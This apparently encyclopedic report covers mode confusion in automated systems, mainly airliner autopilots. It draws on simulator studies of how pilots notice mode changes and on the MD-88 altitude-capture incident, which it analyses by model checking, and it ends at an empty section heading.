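# Mode awareness in automated systems where several components can change the operating mode

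## What a mode is and how people lose track of it

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it behaves and what a given input will do. A text editor has modes if its letter keys type text at one moment and run commands at the next. A car also has modes, since the accelerator pedal moves it backwards when the gear lever is in reverse. Anyone who relies on such a system has to know which mode is active, and this becomes hard when several things can change it. In an airliner, either pilot can change the autopilot's mode, and so can the autopilot's software when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude. Aviation psychologists have studied the resulting mix-ups since the early 1990s, and the same difficulty occurs on ships, in cars and with AI agents.

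*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an everyday case that happened to Degani. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set his car's cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was still on, and nothing on the dashboard showed it. He took his foot off the pedal, meaning to coast down the ramp and go slowly through the curve at its end. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again. The jolt caught him off guard, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

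The incident illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. *Mode confusion* is a mismatch between the actual mode and the one someone believes is active, and Degani had it from the moment he forgot the cruise control. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in the believed mode but is wrong in the actual one. Degani's was lifting his foot and trusting the car to slow down. An *automation surprise* is an action by the automation that its operator did not expect, here the jolt. *Mode awareness*, which he had lost, means knowing the current mode, what the system will do in it, and what will change it. Confusion can last for miles without causing an error, and a driver who happened to brake on that ramp would never have learned that he had been confused.

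### Tesler's definition and Raskin's

The older definitions come from people who designed text editors and personal computers. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, Tesler repeats his 1981 definition of a mode as a state of the user interface that lasts for some time, belongs to no particular object, and has "no role other than to place an interpretation on operator input". In his typical example, a user types a sentence believing the editor is in text mode when it is in command mode, and the editor carries out each letter as a command, sometimes with disastrous results.

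This definition fits an editor well but an autopilot badly, because an autopilot's mode also determines what the aircraft does when nobody is touching the controls. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode more broadly, as the system's "manner of behavior". A machine is in exactly one of its modes at a time, but a complex system has several components, each with its own set of modes. Its full status is therefore a list of all the active modes (a "vector" in the paper), and a person can be right about one entry and wrong about another.

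Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, included the user's attention in his definition of a mode. According to DePaul University's course page *Modes*, his definition has two conditions. An interface is modal for a particular gesture, such as a keystroke, if the user is not attending to the interface's current state and if that state determines which of several responses the gesture gets. Raskin gives the reason for the first condition in *Will Computers Ever Become Easy to Use?* (1997). He argues that people can attend consciously to only one thing at a time and do everything else at that moment by habit. Someone writing a letter attends to the letter and types by habit, so a habit learned in one mode will produce the same keystroke in another.

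Under Raskin's definition, whether an interface is modal therefore depends partly on the user's attention. An editor stops being modal while the user is looking at the mode indicator and becomes modal again when the user's attention returns to the text. This explains why an accurate indicator in the corner of a screen can prevent very few mode errors. But the definition is awkward for a system with several users, since the same autopilot could be modal for the captain and not for the first officer. It is simpler to treat the mode as a property of the machine and attention as a separate factor that governs what each person believes about the mode.

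Engineers still argue over whether a mode is anything more than a state. In *The States and Modes debate*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Chambers (2026) complains that INCOSE, an international systems engineering body, declares the two different without rigorously defining the difference. He considers a mode structurally identical to a state. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) offers a workable definition of a mode as a state in a simplified description of the system, one that keeps only the differences that matter for safety. Two modes are distinct only if the system may behave differently from then on. For example, the amount of washer fluid in a car is part of its state but doesn't distinguish one mode from another, because it doesn't affect what the pedals do.

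### Machines that change mode by themselves

Most of the early examples of mode error came from word processors, where the user sets the pace and the device changes mode only when the user does something. In principle, a user who remembered every keystroke would always know the mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, pointed out that neither condition holds for automation that a person supervises. They developed the argument from pilots' reports and simulator sessions, and published it in a journal as *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995).

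Their main case is the flight management system, the cockpit computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Its mode may change because a pilot presses a button, because the aircraft has reached a programmed altitude, or because the software is keeping the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. So a pilot can be wrong about the mode even if he remembers every button he has pressed.

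This changes the kind of mistake people make. A mode error in a word processor is always something the user does, but with supervised automation the damaging mistake may be a failure to step in, because the machine can keep flying for a long time in a mode nobody wanted. Sarter and Woods add that a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long while, which makes it harder to catch. A second user makes matters worse, because if one pilot can instruct the system without the other's consent, neither knows the full history of inputs, and that history may determine what the next input does.

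Even a pilot's own input can change the mode without his knowledge, because entering a new target value can also trigger a mode change. An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 in a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds the selected speed by lowering the nose. Sarter and Woods list three ways into it. A pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob. He can pull the speed knob while another mode, EXPEDITE, is active. Or he can select a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previous target, because at that distance the system has already switched into an altitude acquisition mode in which a new, lower target triggers OPEN DESCENT. The third route contributed to the accident. Sarter and Woods, who cite a trade magazine's report of the investigation data, infer that the pilot did not know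 he was within the 200 feet. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods therefore define mode awareness as the ability to track *and to anticipate* what the automation does. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study of driver assistance, divides mode awareness into general knowledge of the available modes and knowledge of which one is active. A driver could have both and still fail to anticipate the next mode change.

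### Three sources of trouble

Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to three difficulties, and each corresponds to one part of mode awareness.

People may misidentify the current mode. Bredereke and Lankenau cite the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute. The active mode was vertical speed, in which the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended more than three times as fast as intended, at night and in poor weather.

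People may also know which mode is active but misunderstand what it does. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give the example of a driver who knows that automatic emergency braking is on but believes it reacts to every obstacle, when it detects only vehicles. Displaying the mode's name would not correct that belief.

Finally, people may fail to predict the next transition, including what it will do to the vehicle. Degani's cruise control is a clear example. Andre and Degani mapped its states and transitions and found that only one transition happened without an action by the driver. The system returned to automatic speed control when the car slowed to the stored speed. They also found that the controls looked the same whether the system was only switched on or was waiting to take over at 40. A driver who fully understood the design but did not remember his last action could not have told from the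 controls what would happen when he lifted his foot.

Bredereke and Lankenau sort mode confusions by cause. A person may have wrong knowledge of the system, may wrongly simplify that knowledge when concentrating on safety, may fail to perceive an event, or may forget. Degani had perceived everything and then forgot. A chime when he first set the cruise control would not have helped him ten miles later, but a light that stayed on might have.

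### A model of modes and beliefs

A simple model lets us compare cases as different as a cockpit and a coding agent. At any moment the system has one actual mode. If several components have their own modes, the model applies to each in turn. Several sources can change the mode: different operators, a sensor reading, a protective rule in the software, or a remote server. Each party that relies on the system has a belief about the mode, which changes only when the party perceives a change. A party is in mode confusion for as long as its belief differs from the actual mode. For software, a "belief" is just the stored value it acts on. If the shared state has changed since the software read it, that value is a *stale view*.

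The idea of a belief running alongside the machine comes from Bredereke and Lankenau, who describe the user's expectations as a "parallel universe" connected to the real one only through the senses. This connection always has some delay, even for an attentive user. In their toy example, a machine has four modes, but the user knows of only three. The user's belief stops matching the machine's mode after the second input, but the output doesn't differ from what the user expects until the fourth, so the surprise comes two steps after the mismatch. Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion as an automation surprise that matters for safety. This report uses the term for the mismatch itself, so that it includes the time before anyone notices. Their formal model also has only one user and one machine, but when there are several parties, two people at the same controls can hold different beliefs,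 and both can be wrong.

A *commanded change* is a mode change that an operator specifically ordered. An *uncommanded change* is any other mode change, including a side effect of an order for something else, like the switch to OPEN DESCENT at Bangalore. Operators normally know about the changes they command, but everyone else needs some signal. A change commanded by one pilot can therefore leave the other as badly informed as an uncommanded change would.

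An *active* mode is in force now. An *armed* mode has been selected and will become active automatically when a condition is met. While Degani drove at 60, his cruise control behaved much like an armed mode whose condition was the car's speed falling to 40. Such an activation is somewhere between commanded and uncommanded, because an operator selected the mode, perhaps long before, but the condition determines when it becomes active.

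An *annunciation* is a signal people can see, hear or feel that indicates which mode is active or that the mode has changed. The most important one in an airliner is the *flight mode annunciator*, a strip on each pilot's main display that shows the active and armed modes of the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust.

### An illustration: glances and alerts

Some invented numbers show how much the route by which a change reaches the operator matters. Suppose that a system makes 12 uncommanded mode changes an hour, and that its operator learns of them only by glancing at the display every 60 seconds. On average a change falls midway between two glances and leaves the operator wrong for 30 seconds. Twelve changes make 360 seconds, or 10% of the hour. The exact figure is slightly lower, because now and then a second change falls in a minute when the operator is already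 wrong. If changes arrive at random at a rate λ and glances come every T seconds, the share of time spent in confusion is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

With λT = 0.2 changes per glance interval, this gives 9.4%. If every change instead sets off an alert that the operator notices within 2 seconds, the share is at most 12 × 2 seconds out of 3,600, or about 0.7%.

| How the operator learns of a change | Share of time with a wrong belief |
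|---|---|
| Glance every 120 seconds | 17.6% |
| Glance every 60 seconds | 9.4% |
| Glance every 20 seconds | 3.3% |
| Alert, noticed within 2 seconds | about 0.7% |

Most of the assumptions overstate the accuracy of the operator's belief about the mode. Each glance takes no time and is always correct, and the operator never forgets what it showed. The alert sounds for every change and the operator never misses it, though simulator experiments with pilots cast doubt on this. Two assumptions understate the accuracy: the operator never predicts a change or infers one from another cue, such as engine noise, and the mode never switches back before the next glance. The percentages measure only wrong belief. How often a wrong belief leads to a mode error depends on what the operator does, or should have done, while holding it.

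If the glances come at random moments that average 60 seconds apart, the share of time the operator is wrong about the mode rises from 9.4% to 16.7%, because long gaps add more time in error than short gaps remove. The least realistic assumption is that mode changes come at a steady rate. Sarter and Woods note that many changes can come within a very short time in busy phases such as the final approach. If all 12 fall at random within the same ten minutes and the operator still looks once a minute, the operator is wrong for about 42% of those ten minutes.

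## Simulator experiments on what pilots notice about mode changes

Researchers have tested pilots in flight simulators since the early 1990s and found that they miss many mode changes and see others without working out what the new mode will make the aircraft do. The invented figures for glances and alerts assume that a pilot who looks at the display will know the mode, which is often untrue.

### How the annunciator is laid out

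The flight mode annunciator runs along the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows speed, attitude and altitude. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) illustrates the layout with a generic version from NASA, which leaves out the autothrottle. One column shows the roll mode, which steers the aircraft left or right, and another shows the pitch mode, which controls climb and descent. The upper line shows the engaged (active) modes in green, and the lower line shows the armed modes in white. Each entry is an abbreviation such as HDG (heading select), VS (vertical speed) or ALT (altitude hold). A typical airliner has about 25 modes.

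Pilots select modes on the mode control panel, which is separate from the annunciator and has buttons for the modes and knobs for the target speed, heading, altitude and rate of climb. After selecting a mode, pilots should check the annunciator to confirm that they got the mode they selected. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, also advises crews to call out every mode change.

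An uncommanded mode change requires more of the pilot. Suppose an aircraft is climbing in vertical speed mode toward a selected altitude. The pitch column shows VS in green, with ALTS (altitude select) in white beneath it. Near the altitude, the armed mode takes over without any pilot input, and ALTS replaces VS on the upper line and turns green. The pilot should notice this and know that the aircraft will now level off and that the selected rate of climb no longer applies. Because so many changes happen this way, the US airlines' trade association advised pilots to scan the annunciator deliberately, not only to check a selection they had just made.

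To help pilots notice mode changes, Boeing's displays briefly show a green box around a label that has changed. Boeing's researchers still found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of the changes. Rosenkrans quotes this figure without describing the study behind it, so it is only a rough estimate.

He also quotes a Boeing 737 captain's report from December 2007. The aircraft was turning to a heading of 325 degrees in heading select mode when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The roll mode changed to control wheel steering, in which the autopilot follows the pilot's control wheel instead of the selected heading. Neither pilot saw the change, and the aircraft turned past the assigned heading. They were about 70 degrees off course when a controller corrected them.

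### Twenty pilots on a 737 trainer

Sarter and Woods also describe an experiment in the 1993 NASA report that sets out their argument about supervised automation. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them and took notes.

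Sarter and Woods based the simulated flight on problems that pilots had reported in an earlier survey. Some tests were events, such as a failed radio signal. In others, mostly during quiet stretches of the flight, the experimenters asked the pilots what they would do at that point and what they expected the annunciator to show next.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble with the routine tasks of changing the route, setting up a holding pattern or preparing an instrument approach. The pilots did much worse on tasks that depended on knowing what the automation would do by itself.

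| What the pilot had to know | Pilots who knew it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Both of the main autothrottle indications during the takeoff roll | 5 |
| The altitude below which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways of leaving approach mode once it has captured the landing beams | 3 |
| That vertical speed mode gives way to another mode if the climb is too steep | 9 |

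The pilots' answers about abandoning a takeoff contain a mode error in the strict sense, because they describe actions that would be correct in a different mode. At the start of the takeoff roll, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power, and the annunciator shows N1. The autothrottle controls the levers until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, so if the pilot pulls them back, they advance again. At 64 knots the label changes to THR HOLD, and the levers then stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen pilots answered that at 40 knots they would pull the levers back, apply reverse thrust and brake, which would have been correct only from 64 knots. When the experimenters asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised that they had left it out.

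Go-around mode, which pilots use to climb away from an abandoned landing, becomes available on this aircraft below 2,000 feet if the autothrottle is armed. Eight pilots knew that its availability depended on altitude but did not know the altitude, four did not know when it became available, and three thought it became available when the aircraft captured the glideslope, the radio beam that gives the descent angle to the runway. The answers about leaving approach mode were more worrying, because a pilot might have to leave it immediately to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots did not know how to leave it. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not, such as pressing the approach button a second time.

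Experienced pilots did better on some of these points. All six trainees were unaware that the system leaves vertical speed mode if the climb is too steep, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. Trainees also forgot more often to engage a mode after entering a new target for it. Five of the six forgot, nine times in total, while two of the experienced pilots forgot once each. In most of these cases, the pilot had typed the target into one unit but still had to press a button on another, the mode control panel, to make the system use it.

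The glideslope signal failed during the final descent, and its pointer disappeared from the display along with the bars that guide the pilot's steering. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking directly at the instrument. Sarter and Woods did not time these delays precisely, but they concluded that removing something from a display is a poor way to indicate a fault.

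Most of these counts measure knowledge, so they do not show how often pilots miss a mode change in flight. A pilot who forgot the autothrottle when answering a question might still react when he felt the levers move. The sample is also small. In it, 80% of pilots left the autothrottle connected, but even if the volunteers were typical, the share among all such pilots could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. However, the experimenters told the pilots not to hurry and asked most questions when little else was happening, which should have made the answers better than on a busy approach.

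The pilots were often unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One told the experimenters afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that surveys of pilots therefore understate the problem, since a pilot can fly for years using a few well-practised modes without meeting a situation that would expose the gaps.

Rosenkrans mentions a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, that measured pilots' actions rather than their knowledge. The experimenters triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path, even though the annunciator displayed each change normally.

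### Where pilots look

Pilots can miss a displayed mode because they do not look at it, or because they look but do not take in what it means. A team from Boeing, NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois, including Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens, set up an eye-tracking study to distinguish between these two causes. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the study's design when the team had just finished collecting the data.

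Twenty pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They came from two US airlines, flew only this type of aircraft, and used their airlines' real checklists. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at, and after the flight they took a test of their understanding of the automation. The scenario forced them to leave and re-enter the automatic navigation modes several times. At three points the experimenters also artificially changed a label on the annunciator, twice for the pitch mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot would notice. This is a demanding test because the aircraft presumably flies no differently when only the label changes.

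The team published its results in 2007. The pilots had watched basic flight parameters much more than the indications of what the automation was doing. They frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves, and frequently missed automatic changes. In other cases they looked at the new label but did not think through what it implied for the aircraft's behaviour. Both explanations were therefore partly right. The failure to verify manual selections is more surprising than the failure to notice automatic changes, because a pilot who has just selected a mode knows exactly when to look and what he should see.

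*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 results as evidence that a person can look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. It adds that people may also be aware of information they never looked at directly. A count of glances at the annunciator can therefore overstate or understate how many pilots knew the mode. Asking pilots, or watching what they do with the controls, helps to establish whether they knew the mode.

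Pilots who miss a mode change on the annunciator usually notice it from the aircraft's behaviour. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude from their own studies and from incident data that crews mostly discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off. This usually has no serious consequences, but the crew discovers the problem only after the deviation has begun and may not have enough time to recover.

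Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that when the flying pilot shifted attention from the main flight instrument to the navigation display, the monitoring pilot tended to do the same. Mean viewing time on the navigation display rose from 18 to 52.5 seconds for the flying pilot and from 36.4 to 50.5 seconds for the monitoring pilot. This shared shift can make the second pilot less likely to catch what the first one misses. Jarvis suggests that when accident reports describe inadequate monitoring, both pilots may sometimes have been monitoring the same thing.

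Suppose each pilot misses 35% of mode changes, the middle of Boeing's range. If the two miss changes independently, both will miss about 12% of them. If they always miss the same changes, both will miss the full 35%. Real crews probably fall in between.

### Signals that do not need a direct look

The annunciator displays text, which people can read only by looking straight at it. In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter argues that this makes it badly suited to announcing unexpected changes, because a pilot who does not expect a change has no reason to look. She reviews two simulator experiments in which she and her colleagues signaled mode changes in other ways. The first, with Nikolic, used peripheral vision, which is poor for reading but good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. The second, with Sklar, used vibration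 on the wrist.

In both experiments, instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a computerised cockpit. Their workload ranged from none, with the autopilot on, to the demanding job of managing the automation. They had to report mode changes that the experimenters introduced while also watching for other events, such as nearby traffic. One group had only the standard annunciator. In the first experiment, a second group had a more conspicuous version of it, and a third had a coloured strip of light across the bottom of both screens. In the second experiment, vibration either accompanied the standard annunciator or replaced it.

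All of the new signals significantly improved detection, and the vibration improved it most. Its advantage was greatest when pilots were busiest, when those who received it detected nearly every change and reacted faster. Pilots with the peripheral visual signals still missed many changes. In a follow-up experiment by Orr, Nikolic and Sarter, pilots detected a new light less often if it appeared against moving objects of a similar colour. Modern cockpit displays usually contain such objects, which offers a partial explanation for the missed changes.

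The new signals did not measurably interfere with the pilots' other work. The pilots held the flight path and spotted traffic as well as before.

Sarter also tested whether the signals could indicate which change had occurred. The lights used a different colour for each of two mode changes, and the vibration came on the inner or outer side of the wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes with the lights and seven of 168, about 4%, with the vibration. These totals include changes that pilots missed and so could not misidentify, which lowers the error rates, particularly for the lights, but the rates are low even allowing for this.

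Telling two changes apart is still much easier than telling apart the changes among 25 modes. A pilot who feels a vibration will usually have to look at the annunciator to find out what has changed, so the vibration would supplement the text more than replace it. It is also uncertain how well the result would hold up in daily service, because pilots might learn to ignore a vibration that accompanies every routine mode change on a busy approach. Sarter herself lists managing interruptions among the problems still to solve.

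A smaller change keeps the text and directs the pilot's eyes to what it affects. Pupil Labs' *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display facilitating pilots’ monitoring performance* describes a 2019 experiment in which green borders appeared around the airspeed, altitude or heading after the autopilot changed mode. Pilots who flew a simulated landing with this display looked at it more often and for shorter periods. Pupil Labs made the eye tracker, so it has an interest in presenting the results as useful. More frequent glances are also weak evidence of mode awareness, since pilots in the 747 study looked at mode labels and still misjudged what they implied.

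### Better pilots or better displays

One response to these findings is that pilots need better training and more disciplined monitoring. Mumaw gave this view some support, arguing that courses for a new aircraft taught pilots *how* to operate the automation but not enough about *why* it behaves as it does and *when* to use each mode. Pilots learned a limited set of procedures without the underlying understanding they needed to work out what the system would do next. Because new display designs take a long time to reach airliners, Mumaw wanted better training in the short term and new displays later.

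Training of this kind is different from telling pilots to look harder. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA review by Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), describes monitoring as sense-making rather than scanning. For example, a pilot who does not know that the go-around mode becomes available at 2,000 feet has no particular reason to check the annunciator at that altitude, however conscientious. Only five of the 20 pilots in Sarter and Woods's study would have known when to look.

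The other response is that a few letters at the top of a screen are not enough to make pilots notice a mode change, whatever their training. The best evidence is the vibration experiment. Its participants were instructors, who presumably knew the automation better than most pilots do, and their detection improved when the signal changed, although nobody had taught them anything new. More lessons about the modes seem unlikely to have produced the same gain. The experiment in which 11 of 12 pilots left their intended path supports the same view, although poor understanding of the new mode could also have contributed.

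The evidence favours a better signal over more training for helping pilots notice a mode change, but their knowledge matters more for understanding it. A vibration, for example, would not have told the seven pilots who could not leave approach mode how to do it. None of the experiments compared a group given extra training with a group given a new display, so they do not show how much training alone could help.

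The two problems are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots learn from experience only if they can see what the automation did. A pilot who never notices that vertical speed mode has changed to another mode will not learn that it can, so a weak display contributes to the gaps in knowledge that airlines try to close by training. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems take more time to teach than the courses allow. Woods and Sarter add that when teaching methods improve, competition pushes airlines to shorten the course and keep skill at the same level.

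Boeing has explored avoiding the choice by giving pilots less to learn. Rosenkrans describes a proposed design with seven modes for the entire flight and labels for what the aircraft is doing, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN. Such a label would have given the pilots of the 737 in the wake turbulence less to interpret, but it would have helped little if neither of them looked at it.

Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher who is also qualified to fly several airliners, favors a design solution in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. He wants automated systems to indicate their current state and any transition that is about to happen. Until they do, he recommends thorough training and "proper paranoia", a constant readiness for a reliable machine to do something unexpected, which is a lot to ask of someone who has watched it work correctly for months.

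He also asks for an indication that the conditions for an expected transition have *not* been met, which none of the signals in Sarter's experiments provided. Barshi's example is Korean Air Lines flight 007, shot down in 1983. Its pilots had probably not recognised that the autopilot was still in heading mode and had never switched to the navigation mode that would have followed their route. The pilots on the 737 trainer who entered a new target and forgot to engage a mode were in a similar position. A vibration that signals every mode change would not have gone off in either case, because the mode had not changed.

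## The MD-88 altitude capture and how model checking finds such faults

A mode-change signal helps only if the pilot has time to notice it before his next action. In one simulator flight, the autopilot changed mode a tenth of a second before the captain touched a control, and the aircraft climbed about 500 feet past its assigned altitude. NASA researcher Everett Palmer described the incident in a 1995 paper, *"Oops, it didn't arm."* Computer scientists have since used the incident to test methods of searching a design for such faults.

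### A climb to 5,000 feet

Researchers observed five altitude deviations, including this one, when 22 airline crews flew simulated DC-9s and MD-88s for NASA. The missions were realistic and lasted two hours. Rushby (2002) retells the incident in detail in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The autopilot's pitch modes include vertical speed (VERT SPD), altitude hold (ALT HLD) and indicated airspeed (IAS). In IAS, the aircraft climbs at whatever rate maintains a set airspeed. The pilot can arm an altitude capture, which the annunciator shows as ALT, to make the aircraft level off at a selected altitude. If no capture is armed, a climb in VERT SPD or IAS continues indefinitely.

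When the aircraft nears the selected altitude, an armed capture triggers a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly before ALT HLD takes over. The autopilot also disarms the capture when it enters ALT CAP, because the new mode now controls the level-off, and this disarming was critical to the incident.

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000.

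| When | Event | Pitch mode afterwards | Capture armed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2,100 feet | Captain selects 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | VERT SPD | Yes |
| Passing 4,000 feet | Captain presses the IAS button | IAS | Yes |
| 3 seconds later | Autopilot starts to level off | ALT CAP | No |
| 0.1 seconds after that | Captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute | VERT SPD | No |
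| Passing 5,000 feet | Captain notices and presses ALT HLD | ALT HLD | No |

The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly. As it passed 5,000 feet, the captain had said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He was mistaken about this too. The capture had armed and begun to level the aircraft off, but his own input had cancelled it. Three seconds after he pressed IAS, he turned a wheel that in IAS would have changed only how the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet. But the autopilot was in ALT CAP, where turning the wheel also removed the limit on the climb.

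The pilot may well have checked the mode first. According to *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event*, a slide listing the steps of the incident, he looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the annunciator, and the mode changed while he was reaching for the wheel. If so, he read the display correctly, but the information was out of date by the time he touched the wheel.

The captain still had about 13 seconds to notice the result, the time the rest of the climb to 5,000 feet would take at 4,000 feet a minute. The annunciator correctly showed VERT SPD with nothing armed throughout, but the only sign that the altitude capture had been lost was a blank space where ALT had been. The pilots on the 737 trainer who overlooked a vanished glideslope pointer had the same difficulty. A vibration on the wrist might have prompted the captain to look again, though he could have taken it as confirmation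 of the vertical speed he had just ordered.

Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues note in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* that many reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System concern the same error the captain made.

### The autopilot as states and transitions

The table below shows the relevant part of the autopilot, whose mode consists of the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. "Climbing" means the pitch mode is either VERT SPD or IAS.

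| State | Event | Next state | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, capture not armed | Pilot arms the capture | Climbing, capture armed | Pilot |
| Climbing, capture armed | Pilot selects VERT SPD or IAS, or adjusts either | Climbing, capture armed | Pilot |
| Climbing, capture armed | Aircraft nears the selected altitude | ALT CAP, capture not armed | System |
| ALT CAP | Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | ALT HLD | System |
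| ALT CAP | Pilot selects VERT SPD or IAS | Climbing, capture not armed | Pilot orders the climb mode; the lost capture is a side effect |
| Climbing or ALT CAP | Pilot presses ALT HLD | ALT HLD | Pilot |

A pilot could reasonably have a simpler mental model. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes one with three states: the aircraft is holding an altitude, climbing with a capture active, or climbing without one. In this model, once the pilot has armed a capture, it stays active until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. Omitting ALT CAP is not in itself a fault, because a useful mental model leaves out details that the pilot doesn't need. The pilot may even know about ALT CAP and regard it as merely the way the autopilot carries out the capture.

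Rushby and colleagues test whether the omission matters by merging the autopilot's two capturing states, "capture armed" and "ALT CAP", into one, so that both diagrams have three states. In the pilot's diagram, selecting VERT SPD while a capture is active leaves it active. In the autopilot's diagram, the same selection has two possible outcomes, one of which is a climb without a limit. The pilot cannot tell which will happen without knowing the detail that the simpler diagram omits.

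### Letting a program try every sequence

Comparing diagrams by eye works for three states but not for thousands. Rushby therefore used *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a formally described system can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule. He ran Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a tool developed at Stanford University for problems such as checking hardware designs.

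Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. Six events can change them. Four are pilot actions: selecting IAS, VERT SPD or ALT HLD, and pressing the ALT button, which arms or disarms the capture. The other two are the aircraft nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. He omits speeds, climb rates and the altitude in feet because only the mode changes matter for this question.

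A third variable represents the mental model and records whether the pilot expects a capture. It switches when the pilot presses ALT and goes off when the aircraft arrives. Getting near the altitude does not affect it. The rule that must hold in every state is

expected capture = (capture armed OR pitch mode is ALT CAP).

The right-hand side is true whenever the autopilot is really going to level off. Murφ applies every event to a starting state, then to each new state that results. With four pitch modes and two yes-or-no variables, there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, so the search must end. Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer.

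| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects capture | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot presses ALT | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | Yes | **No** |

This is the captain's incident without his press of the IAS button, so that press was not essential to the fault.

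Rushby lets the events occur in any order, including impossible ones, such as arriving at an altitude before getting near it. This can produce false alarms, which the analyst must rule out by adding detail. For a rule of this kind, it cannot cause Murφ to miss a fault, because Murφ tries every sequence that is possible in the real system.

### Each repair exposes another problem

Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already found the fault by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed during ALT CAP and disarming it only when the autopilot enters ALT HLD. The capture would then stay armed even if the pilot turned the wheel during ALT CAP.

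Rushby translated this repair into his own model and ran Murφ again. It found a new disagreement that arises after two events. If the pilot arms a capture and then presses ALT HLD to pause the climb, the repaired autopilot disarms the capture, but the pilot still expects it. This problem was not in the original design. According to Rushby, it also occurs in Leveson and Palmer's own specification, although they had not reported it. They had warned that the repair might conflict with other goals of the autopilot.

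Rushby's next version suspends the capture during ALT HLD and restores it when the climb resumes. Murφ then found that pressing ALT a second time to cancel the capture works only before ALT CAP begins. After that, the press disarms the capture but leaves the aircraft in ALT CAP, so the aircraft levels off anyway.

Rushby thought the best solution was not obvious and simply made the autopilot ignore the ALT button during ALT CAP. The final run found no errors. It covered seven states and applied all six events in each, except the one ALT press that the new rule blocks, for a total of 41 events.

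The last change brought the modeled autopilot and pilot into agreement partly by changing what the modeled pilot expects. In Rushby's model, a blocked button press affects neither the autopilot nor the pilot's expectation, so the error-free run depends on the assumption that the pilot knows the press did nothing. A real pilot who pressed the button to cancel a capture might believe it had worked.

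The model also has no clock. Leveson and Palmer feared that their repair could make the autopilot "ping-pong" between pitch modes, since an aircraft close to the selected altitude with a capture still armed might return to ALT CAP as soon as the pilot chose VERT SPD. Murφ would not report an error, however fast the switching, because at every step the pilot expects a capture and the autopilot is set to perform one.

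### A forgetful pilot with a light to read

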